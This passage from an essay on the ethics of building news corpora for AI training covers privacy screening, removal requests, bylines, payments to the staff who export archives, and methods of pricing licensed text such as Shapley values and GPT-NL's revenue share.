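The usual reply is that news is meant for strangers to read, keep and study, as historians have done for generations. The Court agreed in *Hurbain* that news archives are an important source for education and historical research. The one judge who dissented at an earlier stage of the case pointed out that scholarly research now depends heavily on online sources, and he saw little room for permanent changes to the historical record (opinion available on Lexploria).

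The reply is convincing for most research that consists of reading and counting. A linguist who compares headlines from 1994 and 2024 reveals nothing about G. The reply is less convincing for a public corpus that anyone can search by name. *From Zero to Hero* (Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2026) describes ArmWeb, a corpus of 4.37 million Armenian news articles, and defends its release partly on the ground that it contains only what the news outlets had made public. The *Le Soir* archive also contained only what had been made public. Releasing such text reveals no secrets, but it could still make an old accusation easier to find.

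Nissenbaum's theory doesn't settle every case either, because it relies on established norms, and people still disagree about what the norms are for training models on news. A practical way to apply it is to ask who could use the corpus to learn things about a named person that they could not easily have learned before. If the files are on a secure university server, this may be a handful of researchers who have no interest in that person.

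### Searching for identifiers

How much screening a corpus needs depends on the project. If the research doesn't need names, the team can replace all of them automatically and accept some mistakes. A team that is teaching a program to recognise names, or training a model that should be able to name the president, has to be more selective about which names it replaces.

The easiest step is to search for text with a predictable format, such as email addresses, telephone numbers, identity numbers and bank details. Arakelyan and colleagues report that such a scan of ArmWeb found 942 email addresses in 782 articles, or about one article in 5,600. Another 8,971 articles, about one in 490, contained strings that looked like phone numbers. Most of these were contact details for newsrooms and institutions, published as part of the articles. The team released the scan report with the corpus so users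 can check the results.

The counts are low, as expected for news, because journalists seldom print a private person's phone number. The counts don't show how many people the corpus could harm. The same scan could have found nothing in the 1994 report on G., because his name beside an account of the accident was enough to damage him. A search for fixed formats also misses email addresses spelled out in words and people whom an article identifies only by description, such as "the widow who runs the village pharmacy". It can produce false matches when a case number or an account number looks like a phone number.

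Software that recognises names can help find them in the text, but it tends to work worst in languages with little text available. An exact search for a name also misses its other forms in languages where names take case endings, such as Armenian.

### Checking by hand

People therefore need to read some of the articles. Suppose the invented team removes the private contact details it has found, then reads 300 articles chosen at random and finds no more. It can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the articles still contain any. But 1% of 38,600 is 386 articles, and one of them could give a stalking victim's address.

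A random sample gives a reasonable estimate of common errors but is a poor way to find rare, serious ones. To find these, the team should use the site's section labels and words such as "charged", "victim" and "inquest" to pick out the riskiest articles. If this produces 1,900 articles and each takes two minutes, one person can read them all in about 63 hours. ArmWeb is more than a hundred times larger, so with the same share of risky articles, reading them would take one person about four years of full-time work. A team working on that scale has to rely on software and check samples of each kind of article.

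The readers need rules, or each will make different decisions. The following would be a reasonable starting point for a corpus the team wants to share.

| Person | Usual treatment | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Replace the name, and remove the school, street and relatives' names | A child with a lasting public role, such as a young monarch |
| Victim or witness | Replace the name; leave out the article if the details alone identify the victim of a sexual offence | Victims of historic events whose names are already part of the public record |
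| Person accused or convicted of a crime | Replace the name if the person is private, particularly in older reports | Offences connected with public office, or cases still of real public interest |
| Politician, executive or celebrity | Keep the name in reports of public conduct | Remove home addresses and unrelated details about family or health |

People who were accused of a crime but never convicted need particular care. A local newspaper may report an arrest but never report that prosecutors dropped the case, so an archive can leave a false impression even if every article in it is accurate. The team can rarely look up the outcome of every case, which is a good reason to replace the names of all private defendants without trying to work out who was guilty.

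Replacing a name with a label such as "Person A" keeps the sentence readable and shows that someone has changed it. Some teams prefer realistic false names because they make any real name the team missed harder to spot. Realistic names are a bad choice for crime reports because they may belong to real people.

Neither method makes a news corpus anonymous. While the original article is online, anyone can paste a sentence from the corpus into a search engine and find the missing name. Web addresses and dates make this easier. *Testimole-Conversational*, the Italian corpus with anonymised usernames, keeps the exact time of every post, so a reader who finds the original discussion could match the posts to their writers. Replacing names makes it harder to find someone by accident and stops a model from learning the name from that article. It won't stop someone who is determined to find the name,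 which is one reason to restrict access to sensitive corpora.

### Handling removal requests

Screening will miss some people, so anyone who finds themselves in the corpus needs a way to object. ArmWeb's hosting site has a takedown process that lets rights holders have their content removed. A person like G. owns no rights in the article about him, so he could not use a process limited to rights holders. The invented team should state that people named in the text can also request removal, and put a contact address in its public notice.

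Internet Archive's *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?* asks site owners who want saved pages excluded to give the web addresses, the period they want excluded and the dates when they controlled the site. The library accepts other requests by email, and staff review each one without promising a result. Having a person review them is sensible, because a request may come from a politician trying to hide a fraud conviction. A research team seldom needs any particular name, so it can grant private people's requests more readily than a library can.

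A removal request should be easy to make. A link to the article and a short explanation are usually enough. Asking for a passport scan would mean collecting data more sensitive than what the team is removing. The GDPR gives organisations one month to respond, with up to two more in difficult cases.

For doubtful cases, the seven factors from *Hurbain* are a good guide. If the team agrees to the request, it should correct its own copy, release a new version and ask everyone who downloaded the old one to replace it. It should also keep a private list of removals so that the name doesn't come back with the next export. Removal does not change a model already trained, as is also the case when publishers leave GPT-NL, so the team should screen the text before training begins.

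### Bylines

Reporters are also named in the text. The Cabinet Office treats a journalist's name and employer as personal data, and a corpus with bylines contains both for every signed article. Bylines also let anyone gather all of a reporter's work in seconds, which could help a government looking for critics or a developer who wants a model to imitate a particular columnist.

Bylines can even lead a chatbot to link a crime to the wrong person. In 2024, Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, found that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot described him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. The most likely explanation is that his name had appeared so often alongside reports of those crimes.

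Arakelyan and colleagues removed the author's name from every ArmWeb record. They kept each article's web address and the name of the outlet, so a reader can still find the author on the original page if it is still online. This is a reasonable compromise, but it visibly credits only the newspaper. Writers also lose the simplest way to discover that their work is in the corpus, which makes it harder to object or ask for payment. Researchers can no longer study how individual writers differ, or make sure that one reporter's articles don't end up in both the training and the test data.

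Sometimes a team isn't legally free to remove an author's name. Creative Commons licences generally require users to credit the author in the form the author supplied, and many countries give writers a legal right to be named that they keep even after selling their copyright. A team that deletes every byline to protect privacy could therefore break the licence that allowed it to use the text.

Storing the bylines separately from the articles helps protect the writers. The invented team can replace each byline with a code, train its model on text without the names, and keep the list that links codes to writers on a secure server. Researchers can then compare writers without knowing who they are. The team still has to decide whom to credit publicly, and the writers are the best people to ask. It is already in touch with the 30 freelancers who licensed their work, so it can offer each of them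 a credit on their articles, a place on a general list of contributors, or no mention at all. It can send staff reporters the same question through the newsroom. If a reporter doesn't answer, and neither the law nor the licence requires a byline, the team should leave the name out of the public files and credit the news site, because it can add the name later.

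## Paying the staff who hand over the text

The invented team states in its draft paper that staff received a "token incentive". Readers can tell from this that staff were given money or a gift, but not what it was for. A token payment is a small sum or gift that researchers give as thanks or encouragement, but a reader could also take the phrase to mean a bus fare or a very low wage. Each of these needs a different justification.

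### What a small payment can be for

Most of the thinking about such payments comes from medical research. *A Framework for Ethical Payment to Research Participants* (Gelinas, Largent and colleagues, 2018) gives three acceptable reasons for paying study participants: to cover their out-of-pocket expenses, to compensate them for their time and trouble, and to encourage them to take part. Training slides from the University of New Mexico add appreciation payments, which researchers make afterwards as thanks.

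| Kind of payment | Example in a news export | How to set the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement | A hard drive that the employee bought | The receipt |
| Pay for time | Hours spent exporting and checking files | The usual hourly rate for the work |
| Thanks | Lunch after the work is finished | Small, with no promise beforehand |
| Incentive | $50 offered to someone who is hesitating | Whatever secures agreement |

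Renaming a payment doesn't change what kind of payment it is. If an employee knew about the $50 before agreeing to help, it may have worked as an incentive even if the team thought of it as thanks. *Remuneration Guidelines*, written for American Alzheimer's research centres, counts any amount beyond what expenses and time would justify as an incentive. By that definition, the invented team paid no incentive, because $50 did not cover the hours. The team's wording suggests that it paid people to agree, when it had underpaid them for their work.

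The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) states in its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016) that participants should be reimbursed for their costs and receive reasonable compensation for their time and inconvenience, in money or another form. The amount should be proportional to the hours they spend, with the local minimum wage as a reference, and a local ethics committee must approve it. Różyńska (2022) argues in *The ethical anatomy of payment for research participants* that researchers have a duty to offer payment unless other considerations outweigh that duty.

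These rules fit a news export poorly. The minimum wage is too low a benchmark for the employees who provide the data, because their work is skilled, whereas a research participant may only have to turn up and answer questions. The employees are also handing over something that belongs to their employer, whereas research participants make decisions about themselves.

Under CIOMS rules, a guardian who gives permission for a person unable to consent may receive travel and other expenses but no further compensation, because the guardian could otherwise exploit that person for money. An employee who is asked to approve the release of an archive is also deciding for someone else. Researchers can pay the employee for exporting the text, but should not pay for the decision to release it.

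### Could $50 distort someone's judgement?

A payment is an undue inducement when it distorts a person's judgement and leads them to accept something they would otherwise sensibly refuse. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel sets four conditions, which *Paying Research Participants* (Largent and Fernandez Lynch, 2017) largely adopts. The person must want what is offered, the offer must be excessive, it must cause bad judgement, and the bad judgement must carry a substantial risk of serious harm. Persuading someone to do what they would not do for free is not enough to make an offer an undue inducement, since every salary would then count as one.

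The invented team passes this test, because $50 for about 15 hours' work is not excessive. But the employees could still be seriously harmed, because a company may dismiss someone who gives away its archive. Emanuel argues that undue inducement cannot occur in otherwise ethical research, because an ethics committee will already have rejected any study with unreasonable risks. Largent and Fernandez Lynch think this is slightly overstated, because a committee judges the risks for participants in general. A well-paid study involving a blood transfusion might be reasonable for most people but not for a devout Jehovah's Witness. Emanuel's argument is even weaker for a corpus, because a committee may decide that the project has no human subjects and never consider whether the employees could lose their jobs.

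Some ethicists also call payments coercive. Joan McGregor argues that an offer can coerce people who have no acceptable alternative, such as those in poverty. Largent and Fernandez Lynch side with the philosophers Alan Wertheimer and Franklin Miller, who hold that coercion requires a threat and that a genuine offer only adds an option. A cancer patient who will die without surgery has no acceptable alternative either, but nobody thinks her doctor coerces her by offering to operate. Their view seems right about money, but staff can still be coerced in other ways. An editor who hints that a reluctant archivist may lose shifts is making a threat, and paying the archivist $50 does not make the agreement voluntary.

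There is little experimental evidence that payment makes people overlook risks. In a study by Cynthia Cryder and colleagues, which Largent and Fernandez Lynch describe, larger offers made people more willing to take part but also made them think the research was riskier and spend longer reading about the risks. Dishonesty is a greater concern. John Bentley and Paul Thacker, using hypothetical studies, found that higher payments might lead participants to conceal activities that the rules prohibited.

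An employee might falsely claim authority over a news archive so as not to lose the fee for exporting it. For a similar problem in clinical trials, Largent and Fernandez Lynch recommend checking participants more carefully before considering a cut in payment. A corpus team can check the employee's authority by emailing the managing director.

### Could it be too little?

A sum like $50 is more likely to be too low than too high. In *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants*, an open letter with 64 signatories, Abadie, Anderson and colleagues (2025) argue that ethics committees worry too much about overpaying people, when underpayment is far more common. They also argue that capping payments protects nobody, because it leaves healthy-volunteer trials to people poor enough to accept the lower sum. They want committees to ask whether the payment is enough instead.

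Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, and it can happen in a deal that benefits both sides. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer gains $10 from each hour of a worker's labour. The worker needs $2 an hour to subsist, has no other options, and gets $3. The deal creates $8 of value beyond subsistence, and the employer keeps $7 of it. Wertheimer described the worker in such cases as better off than with no deal but worse off than with a fair one.

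A fair deal is harder to define. Splitting the gains equally gives the wrong answer when a hiker dying of thirst buys a bottle of water for $1,000. The hiker gains far more than the seller, yet the seller is taking advantage of the hiker. Other philosophers think a fair deal must meet the poorer party's basic needs, which makes sense for a full-time job but not for 15 hours of extra work. Wertheimer preferred the price the same thing would fetch in a competitive market. His standard suits an export well, because companies regularly hire people to move data between systems.

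Arguments that such deals are not wrong can at most excuse low pay, and give the team no reason to choose it. One argument is that the team could have left the news site alone, and the two employees presumably preferred $50 to nothing, so it seems odd to blame the team for making them slightly better off. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that people in many standard examples of exploitation give valid consent, and that if valid consent makes a deal permissible, those deals are not wrong. Even so, if the university pays its own research assistants $20 an hour for similar work, it would struggle to explain why it paid the news site's staff a sixth of that.

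Bargaining power is more unequal when a rich university works in a poor country. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, based on research in Kenya, discusses "ethics dumping", in which researchers keep payments low by choosing places where people have few other sources of cash.

### What the $100 paid for

A payment of $100 for 30 hours of work is $3.33 an hour. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, it would have been $217.50. If the site is American and both employees normally earn $24 an hour, their work was worth $720, and the team paid less than a seventh of that.

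*Typhoidal Salmonella human challenge studies* suggests tailoring compensation to the local daily wage, but the amount can vary a good deal depending on which wage is used. Where the minimum wage is $1.50 an hour and this kind of work normally pays $6, $3.33 an hour would be more than twice the minimum but only a little over half the going rate.

Who should be paid also depends on whose time the employees used. The University of Toronto's *Compensation & Reimbursement of Research Participants* raises the question of whether to pay health professionals who have to work overtime because they took part in a study. An employee who runs an export in the evening has a similar claim to payment. If the employee does the work in office hours, the employer has already paid for it, so the research team owes the money to the employer.

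Even a fair hourly rate pays only for the export. The $100 works out to a quarter of a cent per article, and $720 would be 1.8 cents, but neither is the price of an article, because exporting 4,000 articles might have taken almost as long as exporting 40,000. If each of the 34,000 articles by employees took three hours to report and write, the reporters spent 102,000 hours on them, and the two people who ran the export may not have written any of them.

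### Money for something the employer owns

The employees could sell their own free time, but the archive belonged to the company. Paying an employee $50 to release it creates a conflict of interest, because the company would want the employee to ask permission first, and the payment is a reason not to ask. Changing the amount does not solve this, because a payment that is fair for the work is also more tempting than one that underpays it.

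Largent and Fernandez Lynch argue against "research exceptionalism", the view that payments in research need stricter rules than payments elsewhere. Applied to an export, their argument counts against a team that pays staff privately, because outside research, few people would excuse a customer who privately paid a warehouse worker for access to the employer's stock, however small the sum. They also cite the Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics, whose definition of undue influence includes an "inappropriate or improper reward", so even a small payment can be undue.

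Many countries make it a crime to pay a private company's employees to breach their duties. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 requires courts judging conduct abroad to disregard local custom unless that country's written law permits it. A prosecution over $50 is unlikely, but a university's finance office may still refuse to approve the payment.

The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells its members to refuse gifts and fees that may compromise their impartiality or damage their credibility. The International Federation of Journalists says that journalists should not accept personal benefits for publishing or withholding information. Both organisations wrote their codes mainly for news coverage, so the codes only partly apply to a web developer who exports files. The company's staff handbook is more likely to cover a payment to the developer.

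The team should also consider how its payment might look in countries where news sources often pay reporters. Kasoma, in *Development Reporting as a crumbling tower*, calls this "brown envelope journalism" and finds that in Zambia and Ghana it has pushed reporting on development towards public relations. Ekeanyanwu and Obianigwe (2012), in *The Nigerian Press, Brown Envelope Syndrome (BES) and Media Professionalism*, use the term for gifts from company executives as well as cash. People who give the envelopes often call the money a little appreciation or a token for transport, which is uncomfortably close to the wording in the invented team's draft. Asough (2015), in *Brown envelope journalism*, writes that cash for "transport costs" after an assignment has always been normal in Nigeria.

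Low pay partly explains why some journalists take bribes. IJNet's *"Brown envelope" journalism in Africa and how to combat it* quotes a source in Zimbabwe who says that poorly paid journalists are tempted by anything that improves their living standards. But one Zimbabwean reporter turned down $2,000 from tobacco company representatives while working on a story about how contractors treated farmers.

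*Developing Sustainable News Media in Africa* (2017) defines the practice as buying coverage, which is different from paying for an export. The invented team did not ask the site to publish anything, so its readers lost nothing. But in both cases an employee privately accepts money for something that belongs to the newspaper, whether space on its pages or files in its archive. The resemblance is much closer if one of the two employees also reports on the team's university.

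A customary gift need not be a bribe. In many places people bring something when they have taken up a lot of someone's time, and coming empty-handed would be rude. Such a gift is usually modest, comes after the work, does not depend on the answer, and is known to colleagues. A box of pastries for the newsroom meets all four conditions, while $50 in cash promised privately beforehand is modest but fails the other three. Local colleagues can judge borderline cases better than a foreign team can, and CIOMS prefers local ethics committees to international ones for the same reason. The research on brown envelopes does not settle such cases, and a review summarised by The Communication Initiative calls for more empirical, anthropological and philosophical work.

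### Paying with the employer's knowledge

Telling the employer about the payment removes most of the conflict, because the managing director can then decide whether the employees may accept the money. The team has to do this before the export, since a director who learns of the payment afterwards can no longer prevent it. Approving the payment does not give the team a licence to use the articles.

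If the team pays the organisation, the employees do not profit personally, which is the natural arrangement for work done in office hours. However, employees who worked in the evenings may then get nothing, so the team should ask the organisation to pass on their share.

A service contract is the clearest option for a large export. It sets out the task, the hours, the rate and who receives the money, and keeps these terms separate from the licence. The company can sign it as the supplier, or agree in writing that its employees may do the work as outside contractors. The fee should be due for whatever work they complete, even if the company then refuses the licence, because a fee that depends on the licence is an incentive to grant it. Under a similar rule in the CIOMS guidelines, people who leave a study early should receive payment in proportion to what they completed.

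The invented team can still correct its mistake. Suppose 20 of the 30 hours fell in the working day and 10 in the evenings. At $24 an hour, the team owes the company $480 and the employees $240. It has already paid $100 of the employees' share. When it asks the managing director for a licence, it should disclose the $100, explain that the payment was its own idea, and offer the rest. The director has received nothing personally, so the earlier payment need not cast doubt on the licence.

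### Paying people to write new text

Payment is simpler when people write the text themselves. *Building Low-Resource African Language Corpora* (Mbogho, Awuor and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-year project on three Kenyan languages, Kidaw'ida, Kalenjin and Dholuo. Kidaw'ida has about half a million speakers and few publications other than the Bible and a hymn book. Contributors wrote sentences or recorded conversations for transcription, and the project had the text translated into Kiswahili. The project collected 30,000 sentences in each language.

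A grant from the Lacuna Fund, which supports the creation of datasets, covered "small stipends" for contributors' time, effort and knowledge. Twelve highly proficient speakers, who recommended contributors and corrected their sentences, received a monthly salary.

A stipend like this can pay for the writing as well as the time, because the recipient produced the words. Mbogho and colleagues do not give the amounts or the hours, so readers cannot tell whether the pay was fair. The amounts matter because the stipend may be all a contributor ever receives. The project released its voice recordings without conditions, so companies can use them without paying or even crediting the speakers.

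The project found that people in the Kidaw'ida community were excited at first but did not necessarily stay involved, and Mbogho and colleagues recommend reasonable pay as part of the solution. In the Kencorpus project, which also had a Lacuna Fund grant, Wanjawa and colleagues had not budgeted for payments, and they gave up some potential sources who asked for compensation. This kept the project within its budget, but a corpus that depends on free contributions tends to leave out people who can't afford to work unpaid.

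Researchers can also offer credit. Mbogho and colleagues describe an earlier project in which volunteers from Masakhane labelled names in news text in ten African languages. The volunteers received no money but became co-authors of the paper. Co-authorship suits people who help to shape a dataset. An employee who only exported the text would normally get an acknowledgement, and might well prefer to be paid.

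### What to disclose about a payment

Brown, Galea and colleagues point out that medical researchers have no database of what earlier studies paid, so they set amounts largely from personal experience. Corpus builders could help one another by publishing a few details:

- how many people or organisations received money, and whether the people worked for the publisher
- what the payment was for
- the amount, the hours of work and the usual local wage for that work
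- when the team first offered it
- whether the employer knew and approved
- any other benefit, such as co-authorship

The paper can give the employees' roles without naming them. A team that paid them nothing should say so, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether the team paid nobody for the export or left the payment out of the paper.

The invented team could replace "token incentive" with a statement that it paid the publisher $480 and two employees $240 for 30 hours of export work, at their usual rate of $24 an hour and with the managing director's approval. It should add that the employees received the first $100 before the director knew. This is awkward to publish, but without it readers will assume that the company had approved the payment from the start.

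## Paying for the text itself

The invented team has paid for 30 hours of export work but nothing for the 38,600 licensed articles. Old news articles have no standard price, unlike export work, which has a usual hourly rate. A fair price might reflect the work of writing the articles, what other buyers pay, how much the articles improve a model, or how much revenue the model brings in. These methods can give prices for the same archive that differ by a factor of thousands.

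### The cost of writing it again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of hiring people to write a language model's training text from scratch. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, a slow typing speed that leaves no time for thought, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those rates, a 70,000-word novel takes 39 hours to write and costs $150.

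Researchers compared the cost of paying for the text used by 64 language models, released between 2016 and 2024, with the cost of training each model, counting hardware, energy and sometimes engineers' salaries. They deliberately kept their estimates for the text low, so more realistic figures could only strengthen their conclusion. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. It would have cost 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. Three of ten companies in the study would have owed writers more than their entire annual revenue.

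The invented site's articles average 400 words, so the licensed articles contain about 15.4 million words. By this method, writing them would take 8,600 hours and cost $33,000, or 86 cents per article. If a reporter instead needs three hours per article and earns $24 an hour, the total is $2.8 million. The method therefore gives good evidence that the writing took a lot of valuable work, but it is little help in setting a fee. In Kandpal and Raffel's own example, their rates put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce, not counting printing.

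A more basic objection to paying for the text is that copying it requires no new writing. The newspaper has already paid its reporters and earned money from readers and advertisers, and it still has the articles after the team copies them. Kandpal and Raffel also consider a software engineer who learns something from a blog post, uses it to speed up her company's product and gets a promotion. Few people would say she owes the blogger part of her raise. The comparison works less well for a chatbot that takes away the blog's readers.

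Labour cost is the right basis for payment when researchers commission new text, as they did for the sentences people wrote in Kidaw'ida. Researchers can time a few contributors, multiply the hours by a fair local wage, and pay that.

### What other buyers pay

Prices from actual deals are a more direct guide, though companies publish few of them. According to Mediaweek's *Meta to pay News Corp up to US$50m a year* (2026), Meta will pay for at least three years. In return, it can use News Corp's American and British articles, including archives, to train models and to find information for users of its AI products. That total doesn't show the price of an old article, because Meta is also buying current news.

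Market prices also depend on what buyers could use for free. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that the US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI in one case, arguing that training on publishers' work can be fair use. If courts agree, AI companies will have less reason to pay for old articles and may pay mainly for a steady supply of new ones.

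Publishers are organising to improve their position. The BBC, the *Financial Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Telegraph* and Sky News founded the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries. De Goeij (2026) reports in *Na Mediahuis treedt ook DPG Media toe tot de SPUR-coalitie* that DPG Media joined in the Netherlands and Belgium, following its competitor Mediahuis.

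SPUR writes shared technical rules. It does not sell licences or set prices, and its members still make their own deals. The first of these rules, which it launched in October, gives AI companies a way to record each time a system retrieves an article, uses it in an answer, cites it or shows it to someone, and to send those records to the publisher. Such records could support a price per use, but they don't help much with a research corpus, because a linguist who counts verb forms in 38,600 articles never shows any of them to a reader.

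Commercial prices are a poor fit for non-commercial research for other reasons too. Meta can recover its fee from advertising, but a university that publishes its findings has no income from them to cover a fee. A publisher can also give the university a free licence for private study without losing a sale to Meta, though it could lose that sale if the university released the text publicly.

### What Norway's National Library pays

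A public institution can pay a substantial price for text. Under Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026), the National Library of Norway pays 45 million Norwegian kroner a year (roughly €4 million) for the use of copyrighted material in training Norwegian language models, and the fee rises with inflation. Kopinor licenses work on behalf of publishers, writers and other rights holders.

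The library gets fewer rights than Meta does. It can train only on newspaper articles that are at least a year old, which protects the sale of current news (Nasjonalbiblioteket, *Årsrapport 2025*, 2026). The contract excludes photographs and magazines, and does not allow specialised models that provide news services. The library can give the trained models away, but it cannot share the articles with outside companies unless the rights holders agree.

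Urke (2026), in *Norge betaler for språkmodeller trent på aviser*, reported the launch of the first models on 10 August 2026. They are free, but under Nasjonalbiblioteket's *NB-License* (2026), users may not deliberately recreate the training texts or build a service mainly intended to replace the newspapers' own services.

The contract also deals with owners whom nobody can find. Norwegian law allows an approved organisation to license the work of people it does not represent, which is called extended collective licensing. If Kopinor has that approval, the library's licence also covers articles whose owners can't be found. Owners can withdraw their work from future training. Every three months, the library must also delete every article on a list of removals requested by rights holders, for example because of privacy or libel.

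Small research teams could benefit from such a deal without negotiating one themselves. The contract lets Norwegian universities release research models trained on the newspapers, on the same terms as the library, provided the library has a legal basis for sharing the articles with the universities. The main drawback is the cost. Few countries with a small language would spend €4 million a year on newspaper text, and a single research grant could not cover it.

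### How much the text improves a model

A team could measure how much each source adds to the model and divide the money accordingly, instead of looking at prices. The best-known way to do this is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation.

Suppose a model scores 50 on a test without the news articles or the books, 60 with only the news, 64 with only the books and 68 with both. Together the sources add 18 points. The news adds 10 if it comes first, but only 4 if the model already has the books, because the two overlap. A source's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every possible order of adding the sources.

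| Order of adding the sources | Gain from news | Gain from books |
|---|---|---|
| News, then books | 10 | 8 |
| Books, then news | 4 | 14 |
| Average | 7 | 11 |

If the team had $18,000 to share, the owners of the news would get $7,000 and the owners of the books $11,000.

The averaging accounts for the overlap between sources. Paying each source for what it adds on its own would mean paying for 24 points when the real gain is 18. Paying each for what the model would lose without it covers only 12 points, 4 for news and 8 for books. The Shapley value splits the remaining 6 points equally between them.

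For *n* sources, the value of source *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of the other sources, where |S| is the number of sources in the group and *v* is the model's score. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the sources in *S* come before source *i*. The second is the gain in score from adding *i* to *S*.

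The number of scores needed doubles with each added source. Two sources need four scores, so the team has to train up to four models. Ten sources need 1,024 scores, and thirty newspapers would need more than a billion. Valuing 38,600 articles one by one is infeasible, so researchers use approximations. Kandpal and Raffel think that many of these are still too slow for large language models, and that the ones requiring the least computation, which compare the wording of the training text with the model's answers, are probably not accurate enough to decide what people earn.

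The result also depends on the test. A test on local politics would favour the news, and one on nineteenth-century fiction would favour the books, so whoever chooses the questions partly decides who gets paid. Small differences in score may also be due to chance, because two training runs on the same text rarely give exactly the same score.

Duplicates cause another problem. Suppose a second site supplies an exact copy of the news articles. The model still scores 68, but each news site now gets 4 points and the books get 10. The site that supplied the copy earns as much as the original newspaper, which has lost 3 of its 7 points. News sites often run the same agency stories, so a team would have to remove duplicates before calculating shares.

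If leaving a newspaper out of the training data barely changes an English model, the newspaper's measured contribution is close to zero, however good its journalism. Publishers in large languages may dislike this result even when the calculation is sound. The only newspaper in a small language would score much higher. These scores make sense for a team deciding which text to look for, but they seem a strange measure of what reporters deserve.

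### Prices in a simulated market

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models*, propose using measured contributions to set prices, without calculating Shapley values. One of their methods estimates how much each example would help a model learn, and another measures how closely the example's wording matches the kind of problem the buyer wants to solve.

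In a simulated market built to test the idea, three buyers, each with a small language model, bought examples of maths problems, medical questions and everyday physical reasoning. Models generally improved more when buyers chose examples by estimated value than when they chose at random or treated every example as worth the same, though the last method was the cheapest.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated two buyers dealing with ten sellers over 100 rounds. They assumed that an underpaid seller becomes less likely to return, in proportion to the shortfall. A seller who always gets half the price has a 50% chance of remaining after one round and about a 3% chance after five. Buyers who underpaid did well at first but soon had almost nothing left to buy. The richer buyer did best by paying the full price, while the poorer one had to accept smaller gains early on.

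That result mostly follows from the assumption that underpaid sellers leave. The assumption is plausible for the people the study describes, who write and label new examples for a living and can stop. But a newspaper's archive already exists, and its publisher cannot take back copies that AI companies made years ago.

The model's definition of "fair" is also questionable. In its simplest version, with one buyer and one seller, the fair price is either what the data is worth to the buyer or the buyer's whole budget, whichever is lower. By that definition, the thirsty hiker who pays $1,000 for water pays a fair price, and a university with a small grant would have to hand over all of it. The research is more useful as a warning that a buyer who keeps underpaying contributors may run out of them.

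### A share of what the model earns

If nobody can say in advance what the text is worth, the two sides can agree to share revenue from the model. GPT-NL, the Dutch public model, is the fullest example involving news publishers. The publishers receive nothing upfront, but once customers pay to use the model, all the contributors collectively receive half of the net licence revenue.

According to its presentation slides, GPT-NL did not have the millions of euros it would have needed to license the datasets in advance. Its original budget was €13.5 million, about three and a half times what Norway pays each year for newspaper text alone. GPT-NL promises to spend the other half of the revenue only on continuing the project.

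TNO, which leads the work, also wanted publishers to stay involved after being paid, so data providers can join a Content Board that gives them a say in the model's future. TNO argues that one provider's text is seldom worth much alone and gets its value from being combined with other people's. That is a reasonable argument for a common pool, and it fits the Shapley example, in which the value the news adds depends on whether the model already has the books.

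If the model fails, a developer that paid a fixed fee loses that money, whereas publishers on a revenue share receive nothing for their text. If GPT-NL earned €1 million net in a year, the contributors would share €500,000. If they divided it by volume, counting only the 20 billion tokens of news text, the hypothetical archive would earn about €500. This gives only a sense of scale, because GPT-NL actually divides the money according to use.

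The promised share is half of the revenue in the slides but half of the net revenue in the published rules, so a publisher also needs to know which costs the project deducts first. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that the project's subsidy conditions require prices to recover running costs. If the project deducts those costs before sharing the money, there may be little left.

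### Keller's criticism of GPT-NL

In the analysis that Wolters Kluwer published, Paul Keller, who works on copyright policy at the think tank Open Future, warns that the publishers may end up with "50% of next to nothing" because the model is too weak to attract customers. He blames the project's permission-only policy, which goes well beyond what EU copyright law requires.

His evidence comes from test results that TNO published in late 2025. Edwin Rijgersberg, who had led the Netherlands Forensic Institute's part of the project until that September, compared GPT-NL's results with those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2. At least two of the three beat GPT-NL on each of four Dutch-language tests. Keller then added the smallest version of Apertus, the Swiss model trained on the open web minus sites that had opted out. On a test of factual knowledge where random guessing scores about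 zero, Apertus scored 41.46 and GPT-NL scored barely above random guessing. On the summarisation test, GPT-NL scored about as low as models do in practice.

Keller notes that this was not a controlled experiment. Apertus was trained on more text and a different mix of it, and TNO had not yet trained GPT-NL to follow instructions, a step that usually helps a little.

The comparison does not show that paying publishers weakens a model. GPT-NL had fewer than 55 billion text tokens of Dutch, while one public web corpus has more than 150 billion. It also left out Wikipedia over a licensing concern that Keller considers almost certainly mistaken. A project could pay for newspapers and still use both Wikipedia and the web corpus. Norway's contract places no limits on the earlier training of the models that the library builds on, so the library can start from a working model and add licensed newspapers.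 The drawback is that nobody may know what the original model was trained on. TNO trained GPT-NL from scratch to avoid this problem.

GPT-NL's leaders never expected it to match the best models. In TNO's progress report, the product manager, Saskia Lensink, says that the model has to be useful in practice and that it already does better than older models at tasks such as summarising. The published summarisation score makes the second claim hard to accept, although the project may have used other tests. A stronger argument for the project is that organisations handling confidential documents may prefer a weaker model they can run on their own computers. These organisations might pay for GPT-NL even if the public never uses it.

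The first pilots provide little evidence about demand, because the Dutch interior ministry funded three of them and the other two belong to TNO and the forensic institute, which both helped build the model. By November 2026, DPG Media was testing GPT-NL in its newsroom. TNO's *GPT-NL* project page lists that test and says that part of the revenue goes back to creators, but gives no figures for revenue or payments.

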